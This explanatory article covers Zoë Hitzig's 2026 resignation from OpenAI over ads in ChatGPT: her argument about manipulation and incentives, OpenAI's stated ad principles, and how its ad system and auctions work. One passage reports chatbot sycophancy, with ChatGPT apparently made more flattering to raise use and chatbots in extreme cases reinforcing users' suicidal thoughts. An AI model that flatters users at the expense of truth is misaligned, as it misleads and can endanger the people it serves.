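# Zoë Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT

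## What happened in February 2026, and who is Zoë Hitzig?

Zoë Hitzig is an economist and poet who worked for two years as a researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. She resigned on 9 February 2026, the day OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT. Two days later, The New York Times published her guest essay explaining why. She did not object to advertising itself, but she feared that ads built on people's intimate conversations could manipulate them. She also feared that the income would push OpenAI to override its own rules, as she says happened at Facebook.

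### How OpenAI came to advertising

OpenAI started as a nonprofit research laboratory, and its culture long distrusted advertising as a source of income, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets a Meta-style makeover with ads* (2026). In a 2024 talk at Harvard University, chief executive Sam Altman said that he hated ads, found the mixture of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", and saw advertising as "a last resort for us as a business model".

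Altman's reasons were that ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with the company's, and that he would not like having to work out who had paid to influence an answer. Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026) quotes the passage on incentives at more length. He preferred that richer customers pay for subscriptions so that everyone else could use ChatGPT free. Economists call this a cross-subsidy, because income from one group of customers pays for another group's service. Hitzig's essay later proposed a different version of the same idea.

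Axios and Tubefilter both date Altman's talk to October 2024, which appears to be a mistake. Digiday's *From hatred to hiring* (2025) gives May 2024. *For whose sake*, an opinion piece that the Indian newspaper DT Next republished from The New York Times, places the remarks in Harvard's Memorial Church, and Harvard Magazine (2024) reported his appearance there on 1 May. So more than twenty months passed between Altman's "last resort" remark and the announcement of ads, not the year or so that Tubefilter counted.

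OpenAI's executives gradually changed their tone on advertising during those months. In December 2024 Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told the Financial Times that the company had "no active plans to pursue advertising", though it was open to new sources of revenue. The following March Altman floated an affiliate fee of about 2 per cent when people bought products they had found through Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web at length and writes up the results. Under his proposal, OpenAI would not take money to change a product's placement. Internal documents that leaked in April included a forecast of $1 billion from "free user monetization" in 2026 and $25 billion by 2029.

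In May 2025, OpenAI named Fidji Simo its chief executive of applications. Simo had spent a decade at Meta, where she oversaw the launch of ads in Facebook's news feed and later ran the Facebook app. By the middle of the year, Altman said he was "not totally against" ads. He later told the newsletter Stratechery that he loved Instagram's ads, which had shown him things he would never have found otherwise, as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman's ChatGPT pivot*. In August, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was still praising the product for having "no other stakeholder in the middle", but said ads might come if the company was "thoughtful and tasteful" about them.

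Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* (2026) that OpenAI burned through about $8 billion in cash in 2025, and interpreted its turn to ads as a sign of financial pressure. That is consistent with Altman's earlier description of ads as a last resort. The reason he gave for his reluctance is harder to reconcile with the launch. If ads pull a company's interests away from those of its users, they do so whether or not the company needs the money, and possibly more when it does.

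### The announcement, the test and the resignation

The ads arrived later than OpenAI had intended because, according to the trade publication PPC Land, the company issued an internal "code red" on 2 December 2025 that directed its resources toward improving ChatGPT. That month, reports emerged that OpenAI's models could prioritize sponsored content in answers.

On Friday 16 January 2026 Simo announced the ads in a blog post, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The post lists five principles:

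- Mission alignment: OpenAI pursues advertising in support of its mission and to make AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives, and they stay separate and clearly labelled.
- Conversation privacy: advertisers do not see users' chats, and OpenAI never sells user data to them.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalisation and clear the data behind their ads, and OpenAI will always offer some way to avoid ads, including a paid plan without them.
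- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts user trust and experience above revenue.

On X, Simo called answer independence the most important of these, which makes sense after the December reports. Friar defended the decision on the grounds of access at the World Economic Forum in Davos. She told a panel on 21 January that OpenAI's mission was not "for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026).

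OpenAI began the test in the United States on Monday 9 February, just after a weekend in which its rival Anthropic had mocked the idea of ads in chatbots in Super Bowl commercials. OpenAI limited the test to logged-in adults on two of ChatGPT's plans (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). It excluded anyone who said they were under 18 or whom its systems predicted to be under 18, and it kept ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics.

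Hitzig left on the same Monday, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Her essay followed on Wednesday 11 February under the title "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." In the text that DT Next republished, she says the week of the launch confirmed her "slow realisation" that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer.

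Olson had made the same comparison to Facebook in January, four days after the announcement, and OpenAI's executives were already answering it. In an interview that the journalist Alex Heath (2026) published on the day of the essay, Simo said that ChatGPT's ads would look much more like Google's, which respond to what a person is looking for at that moment, than like the Facebook system she had helped to build. She also expected ads to remain a minority of OpenAI's revenue "probably forever".

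### Who sees the ads, and what the ads draw on

OpenAI offers ChatGPT in several plans, or tiers, and only the two cheapest show ads. The prices below are monthly US prices at the time of the announcement, from Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026).

| Plan | Monthly price | Ads |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Yes, unless the user accepts fewer daily messages |
| Go | $8 | Yes |
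| Plus | $20 | No |
| Pro | $200 | No |
| Business, Enterprise, Education | Varies | No |

Go was the newest of these plans to Americans. OpenAI first tried it in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, as Willison noted in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), a blog entry that shares its title with OpenAI's post. The company brought Go to the United States on the day it announced the ads, so American subscribers never had reason to think it would be ad-free. Go subscribers see ads even though they pay, and the cheapest paid plan without ads was Plus, at two and a half times the price.

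Much of the later argument depends on the distinction between contextual and personalised ads. A contextual ad depends only on the topic of the current conversation, so a person who asks for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit below the answer. A personalised ad also depends on information about the user, such as past chats, earlier clicks, and the "memory" that ChatGPT keeps from one conversation to the next. If the person asking for recipes had mentioned a month earlier that she was training for a marathon, a personalised system could show her an ad for protein powder.

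In January OpenAI wrote that the first ads would appear when there was a relevant product "based on your current conversation", which describes contextual ads. By 9 February it was matching ads to the user's past chats and past interactions with ads as well as to the topic of the conversation. The January post had mentioned that users could turn personalisation off, so OpenAI had evidently planned some of this already, but a reader of that post would have expected the test to start with narrower targeting. Users can turn off ad personalisation, or the use of past chats and memory for ads, in their settings.

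The difference between contextual and personalised ads matters here because Hitzig objected to advertising built on an "archive of human candor", her phrase for the years of private disclosures that people have typed into ChatGPT. Personalised ads draw on that archive, while contextual ads respond only to the current conversation, although that can still include a confession.

Conversation privacy, as OpenAI defines it, keeps chats from advertisers but lets OpenAI's own systems read them to pick an ad, so it does not settle the matter. Press coverage sometimes blurred this distinction. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented 'Archive of Human Candor' Is Dangerous* described the promise as a firewall between people's conversations and the ads they get, which would be a much stronger promise than the one OpenAI made.

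### Hitzig's career and earlier research

Hitzig earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Harvard, a master's in the history and philosophy of science at Cambridge, and a doctorate in economics at Harvard in 2023. From 2023 to 2026 she was a junior fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows, which supports early-career scholars, but she spent much of that time on leave as a research scientist at OpenAI. In her essay, she says she helped shape how the company built and priced its models, and guided early safety policies before standards were settled. She has also published two books of poems, *Mezzanine* and *Not Us Now*. Her poetry has appeared in magazines including The New Yorker and the London Review of Books, according to the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard institute for the study of the internet.

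Hitzig studies privacy and transparency in markets, according to her Stanford Law School biography. She uses mechanism design, the branch of economics that works backwards from a desired result to the rules that will produce it. Her paper closest to the OpenAI dispute is *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (2024), written with Andreas Haupt. In the paper, a designer must collect people's private information to reach a decision, such as who wins an auction. The procedure violates a person's contextual privacy if the designer learns more of that person's private information than the decision requires. This use of "contextual" is unrelated to contextual advertising.

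In a Vickrey auction for a single painting, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If bidders submit sealed bids, the auctioneer learns every bid, including the most the winner would have paid, even though the result does not depend on that amount. If the auctioneer instead calls out rising prices until one bidder remains, the winner's maximum stays secret, but the auctioneer learns the exact price at which each loser dropped out.

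Hitzig and Haupt propose a variant, the ascending-join protocol, which protects certain bidders by delaying the questions put to them. If the auctioneer first approaches a bidder when the price is $500 and the bidder declines, the bidder reveals only that the painting is worth less than $500 to them. According to Hitzig's profile at the Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy, in auctions of several items no procedure of this kind can remove some of the remaining violations without adding others, which is what "maximal" contextual privacy means in the paper.

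Her essay cites none of this, so the link is an inference, though a reasonable one. A chatbot needs information about a symptom to answer a question about it, but answering doesn't require keeping that information to choose an ad next month. The fit is imperfect because the paper is about how much a designer learns in the first place, whereas OpenAI already has the information it needs for the answer and then reuses it for advertising. A cleverer auction would not solve that, because it only limits collection. Someone has to control the reuse, which may be why her essay focuses on oversight boards and data cooperatives and says little about technical fixes.

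An older paper bears on the money. In 2019 Hitzig, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and the economist Glen Weyl published *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. They proposed that a project should receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the sums that n people give, and a central fund makes up the difference between F and their total. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100. If a hundred people give $1 each, it gets $10,000, of which the fund supplies $9,900. The number of contributors therefore matters far more than the size of each contribution. The formula does not apply directly to ChatGPT, which is a commercial product, but in her essay Hitzig asks similar questions about who should pay for something that nearly everyone uses and how people with a small stake each can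 have a say in it.

Two papers from her time at OpenAI date from September 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT*, which she co-wrote, studied what people do with the product, so she had some direct knowledge of the archive's contents when she wrote about it. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* argues that when economic power becomes centralised, political power can follow.

### Gaps in the public record

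Hitzig does not say in her essay whether she raised her objections inside OpenAI before she left. It is also unclear how closely her work on pricing was connected to the design of the ads, which makes it harder to judge how much she knew of OpenAI's plans beyond what the company had published.

Her colleagues' reaction is just as hard to establish. Tangermann wrote in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that insiders disliked the decision to run ads, but Hitzig is the only insider in the article who objects to them. The other former employees it mentions left earlier, for different reasons. Axios reported that some OpenAI staff had publicly questioned the company's push into social media with its video app Sora, and that Simo had assured employees when she arrived that she did not want to repeat her Meta career. Both suggest some unease, but neither shows how staff felt about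 the ads. Altman's public reply that week was to Anthropic's commercials.

In March 2026 Anthropic named Hitzig a founding hire of its Anthropic Institute, a research group on the social effects of AI, where her job is to connect the company's economics work to model training and development. She is also due to become an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins. A sceptic could reasonably ask when she and Anthropic first discussed a job, since Anthropic was then advertising its chatbot, Claude, as free of ads. The answer is not public. Her essay does little to promote her future employer. In it she notes that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and a completely different revenue strategy, and she counts Claude's most expensive subscription among the prices that shut people out.

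## What did Hitzig argue?

Hitzig's move to Anthropic has no bearing on whether her argument is sound. Reports that quote the essay, together with her interviews, show an argument in six steps:

1. ChatGPT's users have built up an "archive of human candor" that has no precedent. This is a claim of fact.
2. They did so partly because they believed the chatbot had no ulterior agenda. This is also a claim of fact, about people's motives.
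3. Ads built on the archive could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand or prevent. This is a claim about what is possible and about how little anyone knows.
4. The first ads will probably follow OpenAI's principles. This is a prediction.
5. Advertising gives OpenAI strong incentives to override those principles later. This is a claim about incentives, and Hitzig's main prediction rests on it.
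6. "Ads or no ads" is a false choice, because other structures could pay for wide access. This combines a value judgment with a claim that such structures would work.

Hitzig concludes that users need protections that OpenAI cannot withdraw when they become expensive. SiliconANGLE quotes her asking for something that is "not a blog post of principles". OpenAI had published such a post in January.

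### The archive and the trust behind it

People confide in ChatGPT about medical worries, relationships, money and religious belief, according to The Star's *A former OpenAI researcher just issued a warning about ChatGPT ads* (2026). Researchers can check this by sampling chats and counting those on personal subjects. Even a small share could represent a very large number of people. SiliconANGLE reports that a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about mental distress, or about one in 800 of its weekly users. Evidence that people hold back on personal matters or routinely disguise them would therefore count against Hitzig much more than evidence that most chats are about recipes or homework.

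It is harder to show that the archive has no precedent. Search engines come closest, since people have typed their symptoms into Google for more than two decades and Google sells ads against what they type. Windows Central's *ChatGPT is becoming a tool for "manipulating users"* quotes Hitzig describing ChatGPT as an "adaptive, conversational voice", which seems to be her answer. Because a chatbot replies instead of returning links, it may draw out more. If search histories reveal as much about a person as chats do, she is wrong about the precedent, and search advertising is a fair guide to what ChatGPT's ads might become.

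In an interview for a Harvard Kennedy School podcast, the philosopher Mathias Risse asked Hitzig what makes ChatGPT's data different. She has said in her interviews that chatbots record what people think, whereas social media records what they do. For example, a social network can infer from the videos a woman watches that she is probably engaged, while ChatGPT's records may include her own explanation of why she is having doubts.

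Hitzig's contrast between social networks and chatbots is slightly overstated. People also send private messages on social networks, and someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom may be asking on behalf of a friend or researching a novel. People's behavior may also predict their purchases better than what they say about themselves does. The contrast therefore supports the claim that the archive is a new kind of record, but it doesn't establish how much the archive is worth to advertisers. OpenAI could test this directly by comparing ads chosen using chats with ads chosen using clicks alone, since its system draws on both.

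Hitzig attributes people's candor only "in part" to the absence of an ulterior agenda. Her explanation would gain support if Free and Go users confided less once they saw ads, but ad-free Plus subscribers did not. If nothing changed, people probably had other reasons for being so candid, such as convenience or relief that no human was listening.

Her warning about manipulation would still hold given that result, because the archive exists regardless of why people confided in ChatGPT. Their trust matters to her separate moral complaint that people disclosed things with one understanding of how they would be used, and OpenAI then found a new use for them. Readers who assume that every free service has a catch will feel that complaint less strongly.

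### What ads could do with it

Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, rather than persuading them openly with reasons. An ad for a meal kit below a recipe is ordinary persuasion. But suppose a man has told ChatGPT over several weeks that he is panicking about his rent and makes bad decisions late at night, and he is therefore shown an ad for a high-interest loan at one in the morning. The ad would exploit him even though OpenAI had kept its promises of conversation privacy and answer independence, since the lender never saw his chats and the answer above the ad may be excellent.

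That case is invented, and Hitzig did not say that anything like it had happened. She wrote that advertising built on the archive "creates a potential for manipulating users". Claims about potential are hard to refute, since no number of harmless ads shows that harm is impossible, but experiments could make hers more or less plausible. Researchers could give one version of a chatbot personal information about its users, withhold it from another, and see whether the first version shifts people's choices more without their noticing. Hitzig's worry would be less plausible if the information made little difference, or if a clear label were enough to protect people.

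Her claim that nobody has the tools to understand such manipulation is easier to overturn, because one reliable method of detecting it would be enough. She emphasizes this lack of understanding in her interviews. A Times podcast recorded in the week she resigned is titled *'We don't understand the consequences'*. The notes to CNN's *What's Behind The AI Talent Exodus?* (2026) describe a former safety researcher, apparently Hitzig, who says AI companies are not fully grappling with the implications of ads in chatbots.

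Hitzig objects to OpenAI finding out how dangerous the ads are by trying them on its users. Her objection doesn't depend on the size of the danger. This is probably the best reply to a sceptic who asks how she can know about a danger that she says nobody understands. Regulators make companies test new drugs before selling them, but they don't require this for most software. Someone who thinks a new product should stay on sale until somebody proves it harmful could accept all of Hitzig's facts and still disagree with her.

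### Harm now or harm later

Hitzig argued that OpenAI's business model would make later ads in ChatGPT harmful. She did not claim that the ads of February 2026 were already harming people. She wrote that "the first iteration of ads" would probably follow OpenAI's principles and that she was worried about "subsequent iterations". Her central question was also about "potentially manipulating" people. SiliconANGLE and Tangermann quote that sentence slightly differently, but both include "potentially". Press coverage often conflated the two claims. Tangermann reported her concern about later ads plainly, but Windows Central ran a headline in which ChatGPT "is becoming" a tool for manipulation, and Gizmodo described her as warning of something "real and imminent".

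Hitzig expected the first ads to be labelled and harmless, so OpenAI cannot answer her by showing that they were. Altman replied to Anthropic's commercials that OpenAI would "obviously never run ads" of the kind they depicted, but this doesn't answer her either, since she doubts whether OpenAI's present intentions will last. Complaints that the first ads were irritating don't confirm her fears.

Hitzig predicted that at launch the ads would be clearly labelled, would appear at the bottom of answers and would not influence the answers. A screenshot is enough to check the label and position, but checking for influence requires asking ChatGPT the same questions many times, with and without ads, and comparing the answers. According to Gizmodo, she also accepted for the time being that OpenAI was not sharing chats with advertisers.

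Hitzig's one accusation about the present concerned engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product. As The Star recounts it, OpenAI says it does not optimise for engagement purely to sell more ads, but reports suggest that it already tries to increase the number of people who use ChatGPT each day, possibly by making the chatbot more flattering. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of the truth. Hitzig wrote that psychiatrists have described extreme cases in which chatbots reinforced users' suicidal thoughts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* instead stated as fact that OpenAI was making ChatGPT more flattering despite internal warnings.

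The best-known case of sycophancy in ChatGPT dates from 2025, before it carried any ads, so it is awkward evidence for Hitzig's argument. If OpenAI was already trying to increase daily use without advertisers, advertising may not be the main cause of the problem, and companies that rely on subscriptions could develop it too. She could reply that ads give the company another reason to do what it was already tempted to do. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how chatbots with and without ads change over several years.

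### Why OpenAI's rules might give way

Hitzig's prediction depends on what she calls an "economic engine". She does not set it out as a formula, but the ordinary arithmetic of advertising shows what she probably has in mind:

advertising revenue = users × ads shown per user × average price per ad

Several of OpenAI's promises lower one of these numbers. The company shows fewer ads because it keeps them out of sensitive conversations and, it says, doesn't try to maximise time spent in ChatGPT. It probably earns less per ad because users can turn off personalisation and advertisers cannot buy influence over answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 million people each see 20 ads a month at two cents an ad, bringing in $40 million a month. If loosening one rule on targeting would let OpenAI raise the price by 10 per cent, keeping the rule would cost it $4 million a month. That cost would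 grow with the business, and the change could look attractive even to honest people at the company.

SiliconANGLE called this a slippery slope argument, which undersells it, because Hitzig identifies what would cause the slide. She was already thinking about the problem before the ads launched. In *Zoë Hitzig Left OpenAI. Here's What She Told Us Weeks Before*, an Intelligence Horizon interview recorded weeks before she resigned, she discussed where the incentives of companies and users can diverge and why AI companies need strong governance. GBH's *Do Ads Ruin AI Search Results?*, a radio interview from late February, describes the ads as her "last straw". That makes it less likely that she came up with the argument afterwards to justify leaving.

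Despite this incentive, OpenAI could keep its rules in place, because it would lose money if it broke a promise and enough users left. It is unclear how strong this deterrent is. Gizmodo cites a Forrester survey in which 83 per cent of people said they would keep using free ChatGPT despite ads, which suggests that OpenAI could loosen its rules somewhat before many of them left. But the survey was about ads in general, and a broken promise about private conversations might drive away more people. If Simo is right that ads will always bring in a minority of OpenAI's revenue, the company will also have less incentive to weaken its rules than Facebook, which earned almost all its revenue from ads.

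Hitzig's main evidence is Facebook, which early on promised users control over their data and votes on policy changes, then later abandoned both promises. Two weeks before her essay, academics at the University of Sydney (2026) similarly argued that self-regulation weakens under commercial pressure. One company's history can show that this happens, but not how often. Estimating the frequency would also require looking at companies that sold ads for years and kept their promises.

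Simo answered that ChatGPT's ads would look more like Google's than Facebook's. That describes the format of the ads and doesn't address Hitzig's comparison, which is about what happens to a company's promises. The likeness to Google may not be very reassuring anyway, since The Decoder observed that Google's search ads had also grown more intrusive over the years. It added that OpenAI's expected stock-market listing would increase the pressure for fast revenue growth.

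Hitzig gives no date or probability for her prediction, which weakens it because she could always say that the bad ads are still to come. New kinds of ads don't settle the question, because OpenAI can change the format while keeping every rule in force. Simo herself wrote in January of going beyond "static messages and links" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*), and by October OpenAI was bringing visual ads into ChatGPT's image generation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation*). The prediction would be better supported if OpenAI let advertisers influence answers, allowed ads in sensitive conversations or removed the control that turns personalisation off, especially if it did so as revenue grew. Several years of rising advertising income with those rules intact would count against her.

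### The "false choice"

OpenAI defends the ads by arguing that without them, ChatGPT would work well only for people who can pay. Hitzig accepts part of this. She wrote that AI is expensive to run and that ads can be "a critical source of revenue". She also cares about access for its own sake. In the interview before her resignation, she discussed why it matters and the surprisingly large share of ChatGPT use that consists of everyday "how-to" and medical questions. A strict paywall would shut out some of the people who ask them.

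Hitzig says she most fears two outcomes, a technology that manipulates the people who use it for free and one that benefits only the few who can afford it. That is a value judgment. People who care much more about access than about manipulation might accept ads with weak rules, while those with the opposite priorities might prefer the paywall. Hitzig refuses to rank the two outcomes because she thinks companies can avoid both.

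Hitzig suggests three ways to keep ChatGPT widely available without ads that exploit users: a cross-subsidy between groups of customers, binding independent oversight of the ads, or a trust or cooperative that controls users' data. Whether these would work is partly a factual question. OpenAI already offers a compromise, since Free users can avoid ads by accepting fewer daily messages.

One workable alternative would be enough to show that the choice is false. It would have to cover the cost of hundreds of millions of free users while OpenAI competes with companies that may not accept the same limits. Accounts showing that business customers could cover that cost would support Hitzig, as would a data trust that had run at anything like this scale. OpenAI's defence would look stronger if the funding gap proved too large, or if free users had to accept a much worse product. The Star quotes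 Hitzig's admission that "none of these options are easy".

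## How does ChatGPT choose and show an ad?

OpenAI has promised limits on its ads, but how it can use a conversation depends on the software that picks them. Its engineers described that software on 21 October 2026 in *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, a post on OpenAI's *Engineering* page. An ad stack is the set of programs that find, rank, price and deliver ads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains the post step by step. Nearly everything public about the system comes from OpenAI itself, because outsiders can inspect the data that reaches a phone or browser but not the servers that choose the ad.

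### From a conversation to a shortlist

OpenAI uses a custom language model to interpret what a person wants over several turns, according to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). Suppose a woman on the Free plan asks ChatGPT to help her pack for a weekend in a rainy city. She mentions that her old trainers leak, asks about two kinds of waterproof shoe, and then types "which would dry faster?" Her last message names no product, so its keywords alone would not be enough to choose a relevant ad.

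The system begins by turning the conversation into search queries and embeddings. The queries are ordinary search phrases, perhaps "quick-drying waterproof shoes". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers with no simple labels, but two are enough to show the idea. Let the first number stand for clothing and the second for food:

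- the conversation: (0.8, 0.1)
- an ad for waterproof shoes: (0.9, 0.0)
- an ad for a meal kit: (0.1, 0.9)

Systems often compare two embeddings by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. The shoe ad scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.0 = 0.72, while the meal kit scores 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17. The shoe ad can therefore match the conversation even if its text never mentions rain or drying.

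Comparing the conversation with every ad would take too long, so OpenAI uses an approximate-neighbour index, which lets the system search only the ads whose embeddings lie close to the conversation's. The index may occasionally miss the best match, but this is a minor drawback given that it returns an answer in a fraction of a second.

A language model that OpenAI has trained further for the job then processes the chat and selects candidate ads. Advertisers can influence this matching through "context hints", short descriptions of the conversations or topics where their product might be relevant. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, says that the hints are not exact keywords and do not guarantee a place in any particular conversation. The shoemaker could ask for chats about wet-weather travel, but OpenAI's model would still determine whether this chat matched.

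### Filters, auction and display

Each candidate then has to pass several checks. The system assesses whether the ad is eligible, how relevant it is and how likely the person is to respond to it. It applies the advertiser's targeting choices and OpenAI's policies, removes duplicates, and checks that the campaign has money left. It also controls pacing, which means spreading the advertiser's budget over time.

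The policy filters also have to assess the conversation. OpenAI told advertisers in October that its guardrails help keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable, sensitive, or otherwise unsuitable contexts", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Some companies that sell health or financial products may advertise if they meet stricter criteria, but OpenAI does not place their ads beside a personal health conversation. Keeping those ads out therefore depends on how well software recognises such a conversation. A question about waterproof shoes is harder to classify when the person asking has just mentioned that she walks at night because she can't sleep.

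An auction selects from the remaining ads and sets the price. The language model that proposed those ads plays no part in either decision. Advertisers can bid through OpenAI's Ads Manager or through outside software, including Magnite's and PubMatic's, but OpenAI's system controls delivery in both cases, as The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported.

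A last check can suppress the winning ad if it seems inappropriate or arrives too late to display. If the ad passes, ChatGPT shows it below the answer with a label, and a separate model writes a neutral introduction for it. OpenAI can also change the advertiser's headlines, resize images or translate text, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026).

The introduction is AI-written text for a paid placement, and it appears in the same window as AI-written advice, so a hurried reader could easily mistake one for the other. But outsiders can check whether the introduction stays neutral, because anyone who sees the ad also sees the introduction.

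The system doesn't guarantee a good match. In August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) described ads that drew clicks at a reasonable rate but ran into problems after the click. The article appeared two months before OpenAI's post, and the system may have improved since, but it is still a reason to read OpenAI's engineering account as a description of what the software is meant to do.

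### What is separate from the answers

OpenAI says the services, models and code that handle ads are separate from those that write ChatGPT's replies. If the ad service fails, the user still gets a reply on time. The model that writes the reply normally has no access to the ad shown below it. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the user has to open the ad's menu and choose "Ask ChatGPT" before ChatGPT can discuss the ad. If the chat history setting is on, later chats can then draw on that discussion.

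The two systems share a delivery channel. In April a researcher worked out part of the design from the traffic between ChatGPT and the browser. According to AI Beat's (2026) summary, the ads arrived as separate, structured items in the same data stream as the answer, mixed in with the words as ChatGPT produced them. This doesn't contradict OpenAI, since separate systems can send data through the same channel. But a user cannot verify the separation by watching the traffic, because it shows only what the two systems send and not how they produced it.

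The ad system reads the conversation, but OpenAI's design keeps ads and advertisers' bids from reaching the model that writes the answer. OpenAI would have to deliberately build a new connection to sell the shoemaker a recommendation inside an answer. This separation is a real safeguard against the paid influence on answers that once worried Altman.

Keeping the two systems separate is a weaker safeguard against slower kinds of influence. OpenAI decides how to train the answer model and which version to release, so it could in principle favour a version whose users see or click more ads without connecting the systems. The company says it optimises answers for helpfulness, not for time spent. Those are commitments about how people at OpenAI make decisions, so nobody can confirm them from a diagram of the software.

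### The data behind the ads, and the switches

The signals the system may use depend mainly on whether personalisation is on. The table combines OpenAI's help page with Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, which adds device type to the list of basic signals.

| Information | Personalisation off | Personalisation on |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the current conversation | Yes | Yes |
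| General location, language, device type | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT's personalised replies in the current conversation | Not listed | Yes |
| Earlier interactions with ads | No | Yes |
| Past chats and memory | No | Yes, unless the user switches them off separately |

A personalised reply can bring something ChatGPT remembers about a user into the current conversation. If ChatGPT remembers that the woman walks to work, it might tell her to choose a pair that will also survive her commute. OpenAI lists these replies only among the signals for personalised ads, which suggests that the contextual system ignores them, though the help page does not say so explicitly.

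If the woman turns off "Personalize ads", she still sees contextual ads. The system can still use everything she types in the current thread, and some people keep one thread going for months. If she leaves personalisation on, she can turn off a second switch, "Past chats and memory", to limit it to sources such as the ads she has hidden or clicked. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls*, this switch was greyed out for a user who had already disabled ChatGPT's memory.

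She can also look through the ads she has seen and the topics the system has linked to her, and delete both. OpenAI stops using the deleted data for ads and removes it from its servers within 30 days. This doesn't delete her chats, so if she leaves the past-chats switch on, the system can still use the conversations that suggested those topics to choose later ads.

Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update memory, don't show ads. Free users can also avoid ads by accepting fewer messages and losing some tools, such as image generation and deep research. Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, must switch to Free to get this option.

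Users' choices about personalised ads also vary by place. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security described a prompt that asks people to opt in before personalised ads begin, but did not name the countries where it appears. An opt-in prompt and a switch buried in settings both let people choose whether their ads are personalised, but the number of people who get personalised ads probably differs greatly between the two, since many people never change a setting.

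### Why past chats have a price

OpenAI's guide for advertisers describes the sale as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. It does not give the formula. The example below is invented and uses the standard arithmetic for ads sold by the click:

value per thousand views = bid per click × expected click rate × 1,000

Advertiser A, a hotel-booking site, wants to reach the woman planning her rainy weekend, and so does advertiser B, a shoemaker.

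| Advertiser | Bid per click | Expected click rate | Value per thousand views |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3.00 | 1% | $30 |
| B, from the current chat alone | $1.50 | 3% | $45 |
| B, with past chats | $1.50 | 4% | $60 |

Based on the current chat alone, B wins despite bidding half as much per click, because the woman is three times as likely to click on its ad. Suppose she told ChatGPT last month that she had sold her car and walks an hour to work. The system raises its estimate of the chance that she will click on B's ad from 3 to 4 per cent. This increases the value of the same ad space from $45 to $60, although the shoemaker has not changed its bid and knows nothing about the car.

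OpenAI does not collect the whole $60, though. In a second-price auction, the winner pays roughly what it needs to beat the runner-up, as MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* explains. To beat A's $30 per thousand views, B pays about $1.00 a click when it expects 30 clicks and about 75 cents when it expects 40. OpenAI earns about $30 either way, while B gets ten more clicks for the same money, so with only these two bidders the shoemaker receives the entire benefit of what ChatGPT remembers.

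That changes if a second shoemaker, C, bids $1.40 a click and has the same click rates as B. Using past chats then raises C's value from $42 to $56, and because B must beat C, OpenAI's income from a thousand views also rises from about $42 to about $56. OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers by the end of August, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), so close rivals for ordinary products such as shoes are probably common. Even without a close rival, B might raise its budget once it noticed how cheap its clicks had become.

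The $15 rise in value for this one woman overstates the gain across all users. Knowing about her commute helps the system distinguish her from people who are less likely to click, but doesn't make her any more likely to click. In the auction with only A and B, the 3 per cent estimate might be an average, with two-thirds of people clicking on B's ad 4 per cent of the time and the rest 1 per cent. Without past chats, the system would show B to everyone, for an average value of $45. With them, it would show B to the first group, worth $60, and A to the second, where A's $30 beats B's $15. The average would rise to $50, a gain of about 11 per cent, which would still matter to a company selling billions of views.

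No advertiser in this example sees what the woman wrote, but her remark about the car is still worth money to OpenAI and the shoemaker. OpenAI could use such figures to calculate how much each limit on using past chats costs it, which is the pressure behind Hitzig's "economic engine".

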